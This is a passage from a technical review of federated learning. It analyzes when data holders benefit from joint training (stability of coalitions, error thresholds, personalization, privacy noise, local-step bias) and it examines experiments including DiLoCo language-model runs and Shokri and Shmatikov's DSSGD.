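When participants hold different amounts of data, they may want different partners. In the example with 5, 5 and 25 records, the large participant does best with exactly one small partner, which lowers its error from 0.4 to 0.39. Each small participant would have an error of 1.72 with the large one but 1.5 with the other small one, because the large participant's records dominate any average that includes them and pull it towards the large participant's own mean.

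The only stable arrangement in this example is for the two small participants to federate while the large one stays out. It meets both of the standard definitions of stability that Donahue and Kleinberg take from coalition theory. An arrangement is core stable if no set of participants could all do better by forming their own group. It is individually stable if no single participant wants to move to an existing group whose members would all accept it.

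When all participants have the same number of records, the only core-stable arrangement is for everyone to train together if that number is below $m/v$, and for everyone to train alone if it is above. If sizes differ but are all below the threshold, the group of all participants is still core stable. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that when small participants are below the threshold and large ones above it, an individually stable arrangement exists, and they give an efficient way to find it. Several participants may still want to break away together.

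In *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) extended the analysis to any mix of dataset sizes. They proved that if one member of a group would rather work alone, so would every member with more data. A voluntary federation therefore tends to lose the participants with the most data first.

They also showed how to minimise the total error when each participant's error is weighted by its number of records. Their method starts with every participant alone, adds them to a group in order of size, smallest first, and stops when the next one would have a higher error in the group than alone. Their example has participants with 1, 8 and 15 records, again with $m=10$ and $v=1$. The last column of the table weights the three participants equally instead.

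| Arrangement | Error with 1 record | Error with 8 records | Error with 15 records | Mean error per record | Mean error per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 10 | 1.250 | 0.667 | 1.250 | 3.97 |
| 1 with 8 | 2.691 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 0.907 | 1.50 |
| 1 with 15 | 2.383 | 1.250 | 0.633 | 0.911 | 1.42 |
| All together | 1.837 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 0.913 | 1.25 |

The procedure pairs the one-record participant with the eight-record participant, which gives the lowest error per record. That pair is unstable, because the one-record participant has lower error with the largest participant, which also gains from accepting it. The resulting stable arrangement has only 0.45% higher error. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the total error of the worst individually stable arrangement is never more than nine times the lowest possible. Neither standalone training for everybody nor one federation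 for everybody has such a guarantee.

The choice of weights matters more in this example than the instability. If each participant counts equally, a single federation of all three is clearly best, because it lowers the smallest participant's error to 1.837. But the other two would each have an error about 0.003 higher than if they worked alone, so they have no reason of their own to stay.

### Mixing the shared model with one's own

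So far a participant has had to choose between the shared estimate and its own. It can also use a weighted average of the two, which Donahue and Kleinberg call coarse-grained federation. They prove that the best mixture always puts some weight on the shared estimate, so a participant with well-chosen weights never does better alone.

If three participants have 30 records each, well above the threshold of 10, plain federation would raise their error from 0.333 to 0.778, but the best mixture lowers it to 0.278. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for moving a participant's own noisy estimate part of the way towards what is typical of others, as this mixture does.

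The formula also puts a limit on the gain. With very many partners of the same size, the best mixture has error

$$\frac{mv}{m+nv}$$

and gives the participant's own estimate a weight of $nv/(m+nv)$. Compared with working alone, the largest possible saving is a fraction $m/(m+nv)$ of the error. In the example this is 67% for a participant with 5 records, 25% with 30 and 3% with 300. A data-rich participant that adapts the shared model well has little to fear from joining, but it also has little to gain, and the cost of taking part could easily exceed a 3% improvement.

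In fine-grained federation, each participant chooses a separate weight for every other participant's model. The table compares the methods for three participants with 30 records and one with 300.

| Arrangement | Error with 30 records | Error with 300 records |
|---|---|---|
| All alone | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| Three small ones together, each mixing in its own estimate | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All four together, each mixing in its own estimate | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
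| All four together, separate weights for every model | 0.269 | 0.0325 |

With one shared average, the small participants would still rather exclude the large one, because it supplies most of the records. If each participant sets its own weights, it can give an unhelpful partner zero weight, so no participant is ever better off in a smaller group.

A participant does best to weight its partners' models in proportion to $1/(v+m/n_i)$. The partner with 300 records gets only 1.29 times the weight of a partner with 30, whereas FedAvg would give it ten times as much. More records make the estimate of that partner's mean more precise, but they don't make the partner any more similar to the participant. A participant with 30 records keeps 81% of the weight for its own model.

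Both kinds of customisation depend on choosing the weights well, and calculating the best weights requires $m$ and $v$. Fine-grained federation also requires each partner's individual model, whereas FedAvg requires only the average. Releasing individual models may expose more about the data.

### FedAvg or standalone training

Averages and least squares are special cases. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, proved a similar result for a much broader class of models, which includes logistic regression. Let $w_i^*$ be the best parameters for participant $i$'s own distribution, and $\bar w$ their average, weighted by number of records. They measure heterogeneity by

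$$R^2=\frac1N\sum_i n_i\,\|w_i^*-\bar w\|^2$$

Averaged over participants, the excess risk of FedAvg is at most of order $1/N+R^2$, and that of standalone training is at most of order $K/N$. They also prove that no algorithm of any kind can guarantee an excess risk below the order of

$$\frac1N+\min\Big(R^2,\frac{K}{N}\Big)$$

on every problem with that much heterogeneity. If $R^2$ is below $K/N$, FedAvg reaches this limit, and if it is above, standalone training does. One of the two simplest methods is therefore always optimal up to constants.

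This agrees with the earlier threshold. When the participants' datasets are equal in size, $K/N = 1/n$, so FedAvg is optimal when $n$ is below roughly $1/R^2$. In the mean-estimation model, $R^2$ is about $v$, and the noise $m$ is one of the constants the theorem omits.

In the mean-estimation model, such a constant can cover a twofold difference in error. At the threshold of 10 records, a participant has an error of 1 whether it works alone or joins a plain federation. With many partners, the best mixture of the two estimates has an error of 0.5. When participants have equally sized datasets, the better of the two simple methods never has more than twice the error of the best mixture. The theorem does not distinguish between these errors, but halving the error could help a hospital as much as doubling its data.

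For other models the hidden constants can be much larger. The theorem requires every participant's training loss to be strongly convex, which means it curves upwards in all directions by at least a fixed amount $\mu$. Chen and colleagues prove their lower limit with a logistic regression in which $\mu$ shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of inputs. With 50 inputs no larger than 1 and parameters confined to a region of diameter 1, the expression for $\mu$ is about 1/1,200. Their bound on FedAvg's error for an individual participant divides by $\mu^2$, so it may be far too loose to locate the threshold in practice.

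Strong convexity also guarantees a single best model. Unregularised least squares is not strongly convex when there are fewer records than coefficients, so the theorem does not apply to the participants with the least data in the previous section.

The lower limit also assumes that participants hold similar amounts of data. This matters because, in the example with 5, 5 and 25 records, participants fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so no single answer applies to all of them. Chen and colleagues also analyse models that minimise their training loss exactly. What they call "FedAvg" is the best fit to the pooled data, and the theorem doesn't cover how close the actual FedAvg algorithm gets to that fit.

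A participant can apply the result to a prediction task without knowing $R^2$. Chen and colleagues suggest training both ways, measuring each model's error on held-out records and keeping the better model. They warn against concluding that these two methods suffice in practice, because the constants matter and more elaborate methods may do better. A participant with only a few dozen held-out records may also be unable to tell which model is better, as in the wisdom-tooth study.

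One more elaborate method ties the participants' models together loosely. Each participant $i$ minimises its own loss $L_i$ plus a penalty for straying from a shared model $w$:

$$L_i(w_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w_i-w\|^2$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is standalone training, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a single shared model. The federated algorithm FedProx works this way. Chen and colleagues proved that it reaches the optimal rate when heterogeneity is high or very low, and conjectured that it always does. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that the exact solutions of this problem reach the optimal rate at every level of heterogeneity, for equal sample sizes and a strongly convex loss. The right $\lambda$ still depends on whether $R$ is above or below $1/\sqrt n$.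 The proof doesn't show that loose coupling beats the better of the two simple methods by more than a constant, although the mean-estimation model suggests that it often will.

### Participants with fewer records than coefficients

*A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (Su, Xu and Yang, 2022) covers participants with fewer records than coefficients. It measures error as the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. It defines the federation gain as the lowest error any local method can guarantee, divided by the error of the federated model. A gain above 1 means the participant should join.

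Let the model have $d$ coefficients, let $B$ bound the length of the true coefficient vector, and let $\Gamma$ be the largest distance between any two participants' true vectors. Up to a constant, the gain of participant $j$ is at least

$$\frac{A_j}{\Gamma^2+d\sigma^2/N},\qquad\text{where}\quad A_j=\min\Big(B^2,\frac{d\sigma^2}{n_j}\Big)+B^2\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{n_j}{d}\Big)$$

The numerator $A_j$ is the error of working alone. Its first term is the variance. The second applies only when $n_j$ is below $d$, because the records then contain no information about some directions of the coefficient vector. The fraction of directions missing, $1-n/d$, also appeared in Nakkiran's formula. The denominator is the federated error, the sum of variance from all $N$ records and bias from heterogeneity.

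For a participant with more records than coefficients, federation lowers error as long as $\Gamma$ is below about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n_j}$. Squaring both sides gives the earlier threshold, with $\sigma^2d$ as the noise and $\Gamma^2$ as the heterogeneity. For a participant with fewer records than coefficients, the limit is about $B\sqrt{1-n_j/d}$, which doesn't depend on the noise. A shared model helps that participant unless the others differ from that participant by an amount comparable to the whole signal.

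Su and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 20 participants and 100 coefficients. Half of the participants had 50 records and half had 500. The true coefficient vectors had a length of about 10.

| Records | Heterogeneity $\Gamma$ at which joining stops paying, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 7 | about 7.5 |
| 500 | about 0.22 | about 0.3 |

Ten times the data reduced the tolerable heterogeneity about 25-fold. The participants with 50 records trained alone without regularisation, but it would barely have helped them with so few records and a signal about 400 times the noise variance.

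The bias discussed so far arises when inputs relate to outcomes differently across participants. Participants can also differ only in which inputs they have. One hospital may treat mostly elderly patients and another mostly young ones, while the same measurements indicate the same risk in both. If the model can represent this shared relationship, the second hospital's data add no lasting bias for the first and may cover cases it lacks.

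Su and colleagues also simulated this with 20 participants who shared the same true coefficients. Each participant saw inputs that varied in only $r$ of the 100 dimensions, chosen at random. The federation gain jumped when $r$ rose from about 16 to 23, where the participants together covered nearly every dimension. For participants with 50 records, the gain then levelled off at about 107. For those with 500, it fell again as $r$ approached 100, because they could then learn all the coefficients alone.

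These gains include coefficients for inputs a participant never sees. They are relevant to a hospital that wants a model for new kinds of patients, but they overstate the benefit for a hospital that will use the model only on patients like its own.

### The cost of privacy noise

Model updates can reveal training data, so participants may add random noise to them. Differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives. A procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if changing one record raises the probability of any outcome from $p$ to at most $e^\varepsilon p + \delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. A participant that trains alone and shares nothing doesn't need the noise, so any resulting loss of accuracy affects only joint training.

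The mean-estimation model shows how the noise changes the threshold. Suppose each of $K$ participants clips its $n$ values to a fixed range and sends a noisy mean to the server. One record can shift the mean by at most the width of the range divided by $n$. The noise therefore needs a variance of $c/(n\varepsilon)^2$, where $c$ depends on the range and on $\delta$. If clipping itself introduces little error, federation beats working alone when

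$$\frac mn>v+\frac{c}{(K-1)\,n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

The number of participants now matters, because it takes many of them to average the noise away. With 5 records each, a range of 20, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives a $c$ of about 9,400. Federation then lowers a participant's error only with about 380 participants or more, up from two without the noise.

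Chen, Wei and Zhu (2026) obtained a similar result in *Personalized Federated Learning for Tensor Regression* for a far more complicated model, intended for data such as brain scans. Each participant's coefficients are a shared part, which has a simple structure, plus a small individual deviation. The participants learn the shared part together from noisy gradients, and each then estimates its deviation alone. Additional partners reduce only the error in the shared part.

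For a participant with $n_k$ records, they show that private federation beats noise-free standalone training if the total number of records $N$ exceeds a multiple of

$$\frac{\sqrt{K n_k}}{\varepsilon}$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors. They describe the required total as growing in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. When all participants hold equal amounts, however, $Kn_k$ is itself equal to $N$, and the required total grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ then quadruples the number of records needed. Longer training also costs more, since the noise added in each round is roughly proportional to the number of rounds.

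In the simulations, the federated method outperformed local training, especially when participants had little data. But the private version in the main comparison used $\varepsilon=20$ and $\delta=0.1$. Setting $\varepsilon=20$ allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost half a billion, so the comparison provides little evidence about how federation performs under strong privacy protection.

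A better algorithm can't entirely remove the error that privacy adds. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error of any private federated method with a given number of rounds. In this limit, each participant contributes the smaller of its number of records and a quantity that depends on the privacy parameters. A federation with strong privacy can therefore behave like one with much less data.

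### What carries over to neural networks

No one has proved these thresholds for neural networks as people normally train them. A network's loss isn't strongly convex, so the theorems on FedAvg and on loosely coupled models don't apply. The exact formulas don't apply either, because averaging parameters is the same as averaging predictions in a linear model but not in a network.

The analysis by Su and colleagues comes closest to covering modern networks. Some of their results hold for kernel methods, which can approximate very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. But their thresholds for the federation gain assume a fixed number of coefficients and more records in total than coefficients. Most modern networks have far more parameters than this allows.

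Experiments support the general pattern. Yu and colleagues trained small image networks on handwritten characters (MNIST and EMNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). They gave each participant only some of the classes but kept heterogeneity low. The table shows test accuracy for their algorithm at two coupling strengths, next to the two extremes.

| Dataset | Standalone | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled | One shared model |
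|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.3% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| EMNIST | 61.1% | 62.8% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 61.0% | 73.0% | 80.4% |

Closer collaboration generally helped when heterogeneity was low, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that looser coupling should work better when heterogeneity is high. Yu and colleagues demonstrate this reversal on simulated data with known true parameters, but that result is much weaker evidence about networks.

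Given the threshold $n=m/v$, we would also expect a crossover like the one Burkhart and colleagues found at roughly 3,000 local records in their hospital networks. No formula yet predicts where the crossover falls for a network, so a participant has to find it using its own held-out records.

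## How distributed and federated algorithms approximate pooled training

The thresholds in the previous section mostly assume that joint training finds the best fit to the combined data. One simple scheme does exactly what pooled training does. The server sends the current parameters $w$ to every participant, each participant computes the gradient of its loss over all its records, and the server averages the gradients, weighting each by its number of records. The pooled loss $f$ is the weighted average of the participants' losses $F_k$, so its gradient is the weighted average of their gradients:

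$$\nabla f(w)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\nabla F_k(w)$$

The server therefore takes the same step as gradient descent on the pooled data. If the two methods start from the same parameters and use the same learning rate, their parameters match after every step, however much the participants' data differ. Any difference in accuracy comes from a departure from this scheme.

Computing gradients on random batches at each hospital is a harmless departure, because the weighted average still has the right expected value. The result is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a slightly different way of drawing batches. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that FedAvg with one local step and equal batch sizes is the same as data-parallel training, the usual way to train one network on many machines. This equality depends on the optimiser, though. AdamW, the usual optimiser for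 language models, scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so averaging AdamW steps that participants computed separately gives a different result from applying AdamW to the averaged gradient.

Linear regression needs only one exchange. Each participant sends its fitted coefficients $\hat\beta_k$ and the matrix $X_k^\top X_k$ computed from its table of inputs, and the server calculates

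$$\Big(\sum_k X_k^\top X_k\Big)^{-1}\sum_k X_k^\top X_k\,\hat\beta_k$$

Averaging the estimates $\hat\beta_k$ with weights $X_k^\top X_k$ gives exactly the least-squares fit to the pooled data, because $X_k^\top X_k\hat\beta_k = X_k^\top y_k$, where $y_k$ are the participant's outcomes. Zhou and colleagues review this family of methods, which weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. A plain average does not account for how precisely each participant's records determine each coefficient, which is why it gave about six times the excess risk of pooling for the ten participants with 60 records and 50 inputs each.

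Neural networks have no such formula and need thousands of steps, so exchanging gradients at every step requires a lot of communication. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the training of a 10-billion-parameter model across datacentres. Keeping the processors computing half the time required a link of about 105 gigabits per second with an exchange at every step, but only 1.4 gigabits per second with an exchange every 100 steps.

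### DSSGD

DSSGD saves communication by sending only some of the parameter changes. Shokri and Shmatikov have every participant repeat the following steps:

1. Download some or all of the parameters from the server and overwrite the local copies.
2. Train for one epoch on the local data.
3. Calculate how much each parameter changed during that epoch.
4. Select a fixed fraction of the changes, starting with the largest. Alternatively, select at random among those above a threshold.
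5. Clip the selected changes to a fixed range, add noise if privacy requires it, and upload them.

The server adds the uploads to its own parameters instead of averaging them, so if $K$ participants start from the same parameters and upload together, the model moves $K$ times as far as their average change. The learning rate has to be small enough to allow for this.

Participants can take turns in a fixed order, called round robin, or work asynchronously. In the asynchronous experiments, each participant had a 50% chance of starting from parameters that were one epoch out of date.

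When participants in round robin upload and download all parameters, without clipping or noise, the server's parameters after each turn are those of the participant who has just finished. The algorithm is then stochastic gradient descent that visits the data one owner at a time. Shokri and Shmatikov gave each participant a random sample of a benchmark dataset, so the order hardly mattered, and round robin came closest to the accuracy of pooled training. Their result doesn't show what would happen with heterogeneous participants, where each turn pulls the model towards one owner's data.

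Partial uploading also discards information. In most of the experiments, participants downloaded all parameters at the start of each epoch, which erased any changes they had not uploaded. If a parameter always changes much less than the others, the server may never receive its changes, even when every participant would move it in the same direction.

In return, the uploads are small. With 90 participants each sending a tenth of a network of 140,000 parameters, they come to about 5 megabytes per epoch. (The paper gives 38.5 megabytes, but its calculation counts bits.)

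### FedAvg and the bias from local steps

In FedAvg, each participant takes $s$ gradient steps on its own data and then sends all its parameters. With $s=1$ and full gradients, this is pooled gradient descent, but with more steps it generally converges to a different model.

For example, suppose participants A and B hold equal amounts of data and train a single parameter $w$, with losses $\tfrac12w^2$ for A and $\tfrac12\cdot4(w-1)^2$ for B. A's loss is lowest at $w=0$ and B's at $w=1$. B's loss has four times the curvature, so the pooled optimum, where $w+4(w-1)=0$, is at $w=0.8$.

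With a step size of 0.1, each step leaves A with 0.9 of its distance from 0, and B with 0.6 of its distance from 1. After $s$ steps from a shared value $w$, A is at $0.9^s w$ and B is at $1-0.6^s(1-w)$. FedAvg settles where the average of these two equals $w$:

$$w=\frac{1-0.6^s}{(1-0.9^s)+(1-0.6^s)}$$

The table also shows how far the pooled loss is above its minimum, and how much of the distance to FedAvg's fixed point remains after each round.

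| Local steps per round | FedAvg settles at | Excess pooled loss | Distance remaining after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.001 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.014 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.048 | 18% |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.113 | 0% |

More local steps make FedAvg converge in fewer rounds, but to a worse value. B's loss is steep, so B moves quickly on its first step. After a few steps it is close to 1 and has almost stopped, while A is still moving towards 0. With unlimited steps, each participant returns its own optimum, and the average no longer reflects that B's loss rises four times as fast as A's.

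The bias is an error only relative to the pooled loss. It benefits A, whose loss falls from 0.32 to 0.18 when local steps increase from one to ten, while B's rises from 0.08 to 0.31. Taking turns, as in round-robin DSSGD with full sharing, would be worse for at least one of them at any moment. With ten steps per turn, the model would alternate between 0.35 after A's turn and nearly 1 after B's.

Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, calculated the largest bias possible when all losses are quadratic with curvatures between $\mu$ and $L$. Let $\zeta$ be the root-mean-square size of the participants' gradients at the pooled optimum, which measures how strongly they disagree there. Let $\chi$ be the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates at which a round of local training can correct an error. It equals $L/\mu$ with one local step and falls towards 1 with more, which allows faster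 convergence. The largest possible bias is

$$\zeta\,\frac{L-\mu\chi}{2\mu L\sqrt{\chi}}$$

In the example, $\mu=1$, $L=4$ and $\zeta=0.8$. With ten local steps, $\chi$ is 1.53 and the formula gives 0.200. The actual bias is 0.196, so the example is close to the worst case for these curvatures.

Wang also proved that, at the same $\chi$, no method that rescales the participants' gradients by one fixed function of curvature has a lower worst-case bias. These methods include FedProx, where a stronger penalty for moving away from the shared model reduces the bias but slows convergence. Methods such as SCAFFOLD avoid this trade-off by correcting each participant's steps so that the pooled optimum remains a fixed point.

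FedAvg has no bias on quadratic losses if the participants have the same optimum or the same curvature. In linear regression, the curvature depends only on the inputs. If two hospitals had the same mix of patients, the relationship between measurements and outcomes could therefore differ between them, and FedAvg would still reach the pooled optimum. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) shows that with other losses, random gradient noise can bias FedAvg even when all participants have the same loss function.

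*The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) points out that smaller steps reduce the bias. However, they also give up much of the speed. In the example, ten local steps of 0.01 bring FedAvg to 0.778, but each round then makes slightly less progress than a single step of 0.1, which has no bias. It is more useful to start with large steps and shrink them as training proceeds.

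### Missing the pooled optimum at little cost

The bias matters much less when participants differ only by chance. Su and colleagues simulated linear regression with 25 participants, 100 coefficients and 500 records per participant. All participants had the same true coefficients, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. The gradient of the pooled loss quickly fell to zero with one local step but stayed well above zero with five or ten, so FedAvg never reached the pooled optimum in those cases. Even so, its estimates with five or ten steps ended almost as close to the true coefficients as with one, and it needed only about a fifth or a tenth as many rounds.

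The pooled optimum is itself an estimate from 12,500 noisy records. By the least-squares formula from earlier, its expected squared distance from the truth is $0.25\cdot100/12{,}399$, or 0.0020. With unlimited local steps, FedAvg would average 25 separate fits. Each fit has an expected squared error of $0.25\cdot100/399=0.063$, and the error of their average is 0.0025. Even in this extreme case, FedAvg's root-mean-square distance from the truth would be only about 12% larger than that of pooled training, and the gap is presumably smaller with five or ten local steps.

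Su and colleagues proved a more general result for participants who share the same true relationship but may have different inputs. If the combined records cover every direction of the coefficient vector well, FedAvg's squared error falls in proportion to $d/N$, the number of coefficients divided by the total number of records. No method can achieve a better rate even with pooled data, although the constant factor in FedAvg's error can be larger than with pooled training.

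The simulation was a favourable case because each participant had five records per coefficient. The earlier participants with 60 records for 50 coefficients would do much worse with many local steps, because their separate fits are so poor. Differences between participants' true relationships also affect the result. In the example of A and B, FedAvg settles at 0.604 however many records the participants collect.

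### Does joint training act as a regulariser?

Shokri and Shmatikov think that the departures from pooled training can be beneficial. They attribute DSSGD's accuracy to the randomness of partial updates, outdated parameters and participants overwriting each other's changes, which they say keeps a model from fitting a small local dataset too closely. They compare this to dropout, a regularisation method that switches off random parts of a network during training. If they are right, joint training could generalise better than pooled training.

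Their results provide little support for this. On photographs of house numbers, a network that updated only 10% of its parameters at each step reached 93.12% accuracy, compared with 92.99% for one that updated all of them. The difference is 13 of 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. The introduction presents the 93.12% as a result for distributed participants, but the results section lists it under selective updating without distributed training. In the other three combinations of dataset and network, updating 10% of parameters gave slightly lower accuracy than updating all of them. Updating 1% gave lower accuracy in all four.

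Noise in the updates can't help a linear model trained on squared error. If the noise averages to zero, it leaves the average result unchanged and scatters individual results around it, which raises the expected error. Any benefit must come from the more complicated loss of a neural network. Averaging also weakens the explanation that noise regularises the model, because it cancels part of that noise.

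*What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) points out that local steps reduce the influence of participants whose losses curve steeply, as happened to B. This may improve generalisation when a few problematic participants distort the pooled loss. For example, if one hospital's software recorded a blood value in the wrong unit, making the numbers a thousand times too large, that hospital's loss would curve extremely steeply in the affected coefficient and would dominate the pooled fit. Local steps would limit its influence. But a loss can also curve steeply because a participant's records are especially informative, and then reducing that participant's influence wastes information.

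*Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023) compared synchronous training of neural networks, which averages gradients at every step, with training that averages models after several local steps. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adding local steps consistently improved generalisation if the learning rate was small and training was long enough. Synchronous training with early stopping still generalised worse, even when its training loss was higher, which suggests that local steps do not help merely by optimising the training loss less thoroughly.

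Ju, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Theoretically Quantify the Impacts of Local Updates*, derived the exact error of a linear model trained with one, several or unlimited local steps. They found that a best number of local steps exists only in some cases, which may explain why experiments disagree about whether local steps help. They assumed that each participant gets new records in every round, so their results don't cover the situation Shokri and Shmatikov had in mind, in which a participant trains repeatedly on the same few hundred records.

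Whoever holds the pooled data can divide them at random among simulated participants and run the same algorithm, with the same noise and partial updates if those help. Even a reliable benefit from local steps would therefore not be an advantage of keeping data apart. The regularisation hypothesis could explain why a federated model beats one particular pooled model, as has happened in some clinical studies, but the comparison would then show mainly that the pooled model needed better regularisation.

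### A predicted deficit at equal compute

In *Scaling Law Analysis in Federated Learning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on the gap between training and test error for both federated and pooled training. Contrary to the regularisation hypothesis, they conclude from this bound that, at equal total compute, federated training has a smaller optimal model size than pooled training and generalises worse, even at that size.

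The theorem applies in the limit of endless training. It assumes that the loss is quadratic near a minimum, that the gradient noise is Gaussian, and that the averaged noise shrinks faster than $1/n$ as the number of participants $n$ grows. It also requires $n$ to exceed a threshold, which is between 4 and 19 participants for the values that Chen, Yang and colleagues fitted to their experiments.

The proof doesn't establish the deficit, for three reasons:

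- A higher upper bound on the gap doesn't imply a higher error.
- To find the optimal model size, the proof sets the derivative of the bound with respect to the amount of data per participant to zero. Minimising the bound over model size would require the derivative with respect to model size.
- The compute isn't equal. The definition of compute is dataset size times training rounds, and both regimes use the same total data, but the pooled run gets only $1/n$ as many rounds.

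Chen, Yang and colleagues trained image networks of 12 to 75 million parameters on 60,000 photographs, either pooled or divided among 3 to 50 participants. They then froze each network and tested how well a simple classifier could use its features. Federated networks did worse than pooled ones, even with five participants, and the gap widened with more participants.

Every run processed 900,000 images, or 15 passes over the data, in batches of 1,024. The pooled network therefore took about 880 consecutive steps. If 50 participants divide the same total evenly, each takes only about 18. Averaging the 50 models can't make up for the hundreds of missing steps, so undertraining probably explains much of the deficit. Heterogeneity may have contributed, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the data were heterogeneous. The main text describes a strongly heterogeneous division by default,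 while the appendix lists the data as IID.

The result still matters for participants who have a fixed computing budget and can't train for longer, but the comparison is different for a federation that can run more rounds.

### Language models that rarely synchronise

The most precise measurements of the effects of infrequent exchange come from language models. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is a variant of FedAvg for groups of processors connected by slow links. Each group trains its own copy of the model, called a replica, for a fixed number of AdamW steps. The server then averages the replicas' changes, treats the average as a gradient and applies momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Without momentum and with an outer learning rate of 1, the server would average the models, as in FedAvg.

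Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with data-parallel training, which is equivalent to pooled training. For each model size, both methods trained on the same total amount of text. DiLoCo synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows the loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Parameters | Data-parallel | DiLoCo, 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
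| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not run |

With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than that of data-parallel training for the smallest model, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. With two replicas, it did slightly better than data-parallel training from 2.4 billion parameters upwards.

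The runs with one replica suggest that dividing the data does not itself improve generalisation, since they use undivided data and still beat data-parallel training at every size. Charles and colleagues attribute this advantage to the occasional momentum step. Two replicas never did better than one, and four always did worse. Dividing the data therefore slightly worsened the results, though the better optimiser sometimes more than made up for it.

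These results are compatible with the deficit that Chen, Yang and colleagues measured, because the two experiments divide the work differently. DiLoCo splits each batch among the replicas, so adding replicas at a given total batch size doesn't reduce the number of consecutive steps. Charles and colleagues also tuned the batch size and learning rates separately for each method and number of replicas, for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. For the two largest models, they extrapolated these settings from the smaller ones.

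They also varied the interval between exchanges from 1 to 300 steps. Exchanging at every step gave the highest loss, presumably because momentum on top of AdamW works badly at that frequency. Among the other intervals, longer ones gave higher loss, though the increase was smaller for larger models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* attributes this increase to replicas drifting apart between exchanges, which makes their average change a worse approximation of the step that frequent synchronisation would have taken.

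These experiments are limited evidence about the five hospitals for two reasons. The replicas trained on random portions of the same web text, so their data were IID. The models also trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, so they were at much less risk of overfitting than a participant with a few hundred records.

Work from 2026 relaxes synchronisation further. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exchange among all replicas with partial exchanges, which keep disagreement between replicas low but do not eliminate it. Its training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched it, and it tolerated communication failures better. Replicas can also keep training during an exchange and apply the result a few steps late. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that such short delays have little effect on model quality. This agrees with Shokri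 and Shmatikov's finding that DSSGD tolerates outdated parameters, although it is more cautious to conclude that outdated parameters reduce accuracy slightly than that the added randomness helps.

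## Experiments that divide a benchmark dataset among participants

The simplest way to compare the regimes is to divide a public dataset among simulated participants and train under each regime. The researcher controls how much data each participant has and how much the participants differ. Two studies, by Shokri and Shmatikov in 2015 and by Lyu and colleagues in 2019, established the usual form of this comparison.

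### The 2015 figures

Shokri and Shmatikov used two collections of digit images. MNIST has 60,000 centred, handwritten digits for training. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, many with distracting objects at the sides, and they trained on 100,000 of these. They simulated 30, 90 or 150 participants and gave each a random 1% of the training images (600 for MNIST and 1,000 for SVHN). They tried a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The networks had about 105,000 to 402,000 parameters.

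The table shows the highest accuracy on 10,000 test images. The middle columns give the fraction of parameters "shared".

| Task and network | Standalone | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 93.16% | 96.45% | 98.71% | 99.14% | 99.17% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 88.32% | 91.71% | 97.07% | 98.00% | 98.10% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 81.82% | 74.81% | 89.86% | 93.12% | 92.99% |
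| SVHN, fully connected | 51.36% | 65.42% | 78.33% | 83.94% | 84.76% |

According to the table's caption, all the figures in the middle columns, like the 93.12% discussed in the previous section, come from a single learner that had the whole training set and updated its parameters selectively. They show that one learner can skip 90% of its parameter updates and lose almost no accuracy, but they don't measure what 30 or 150 participants achieve together.

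This also affects how to interpret the 74.81% on SVHN, the only result below standalone training. That network was trained on 100,000 images but updated only about 300 parameters per step, while the standalone network was trained on 1,000 images and updated all of its parameters. The result shows that very sparse updates train this network badly, but it doesn't show whether participants should collaborate.

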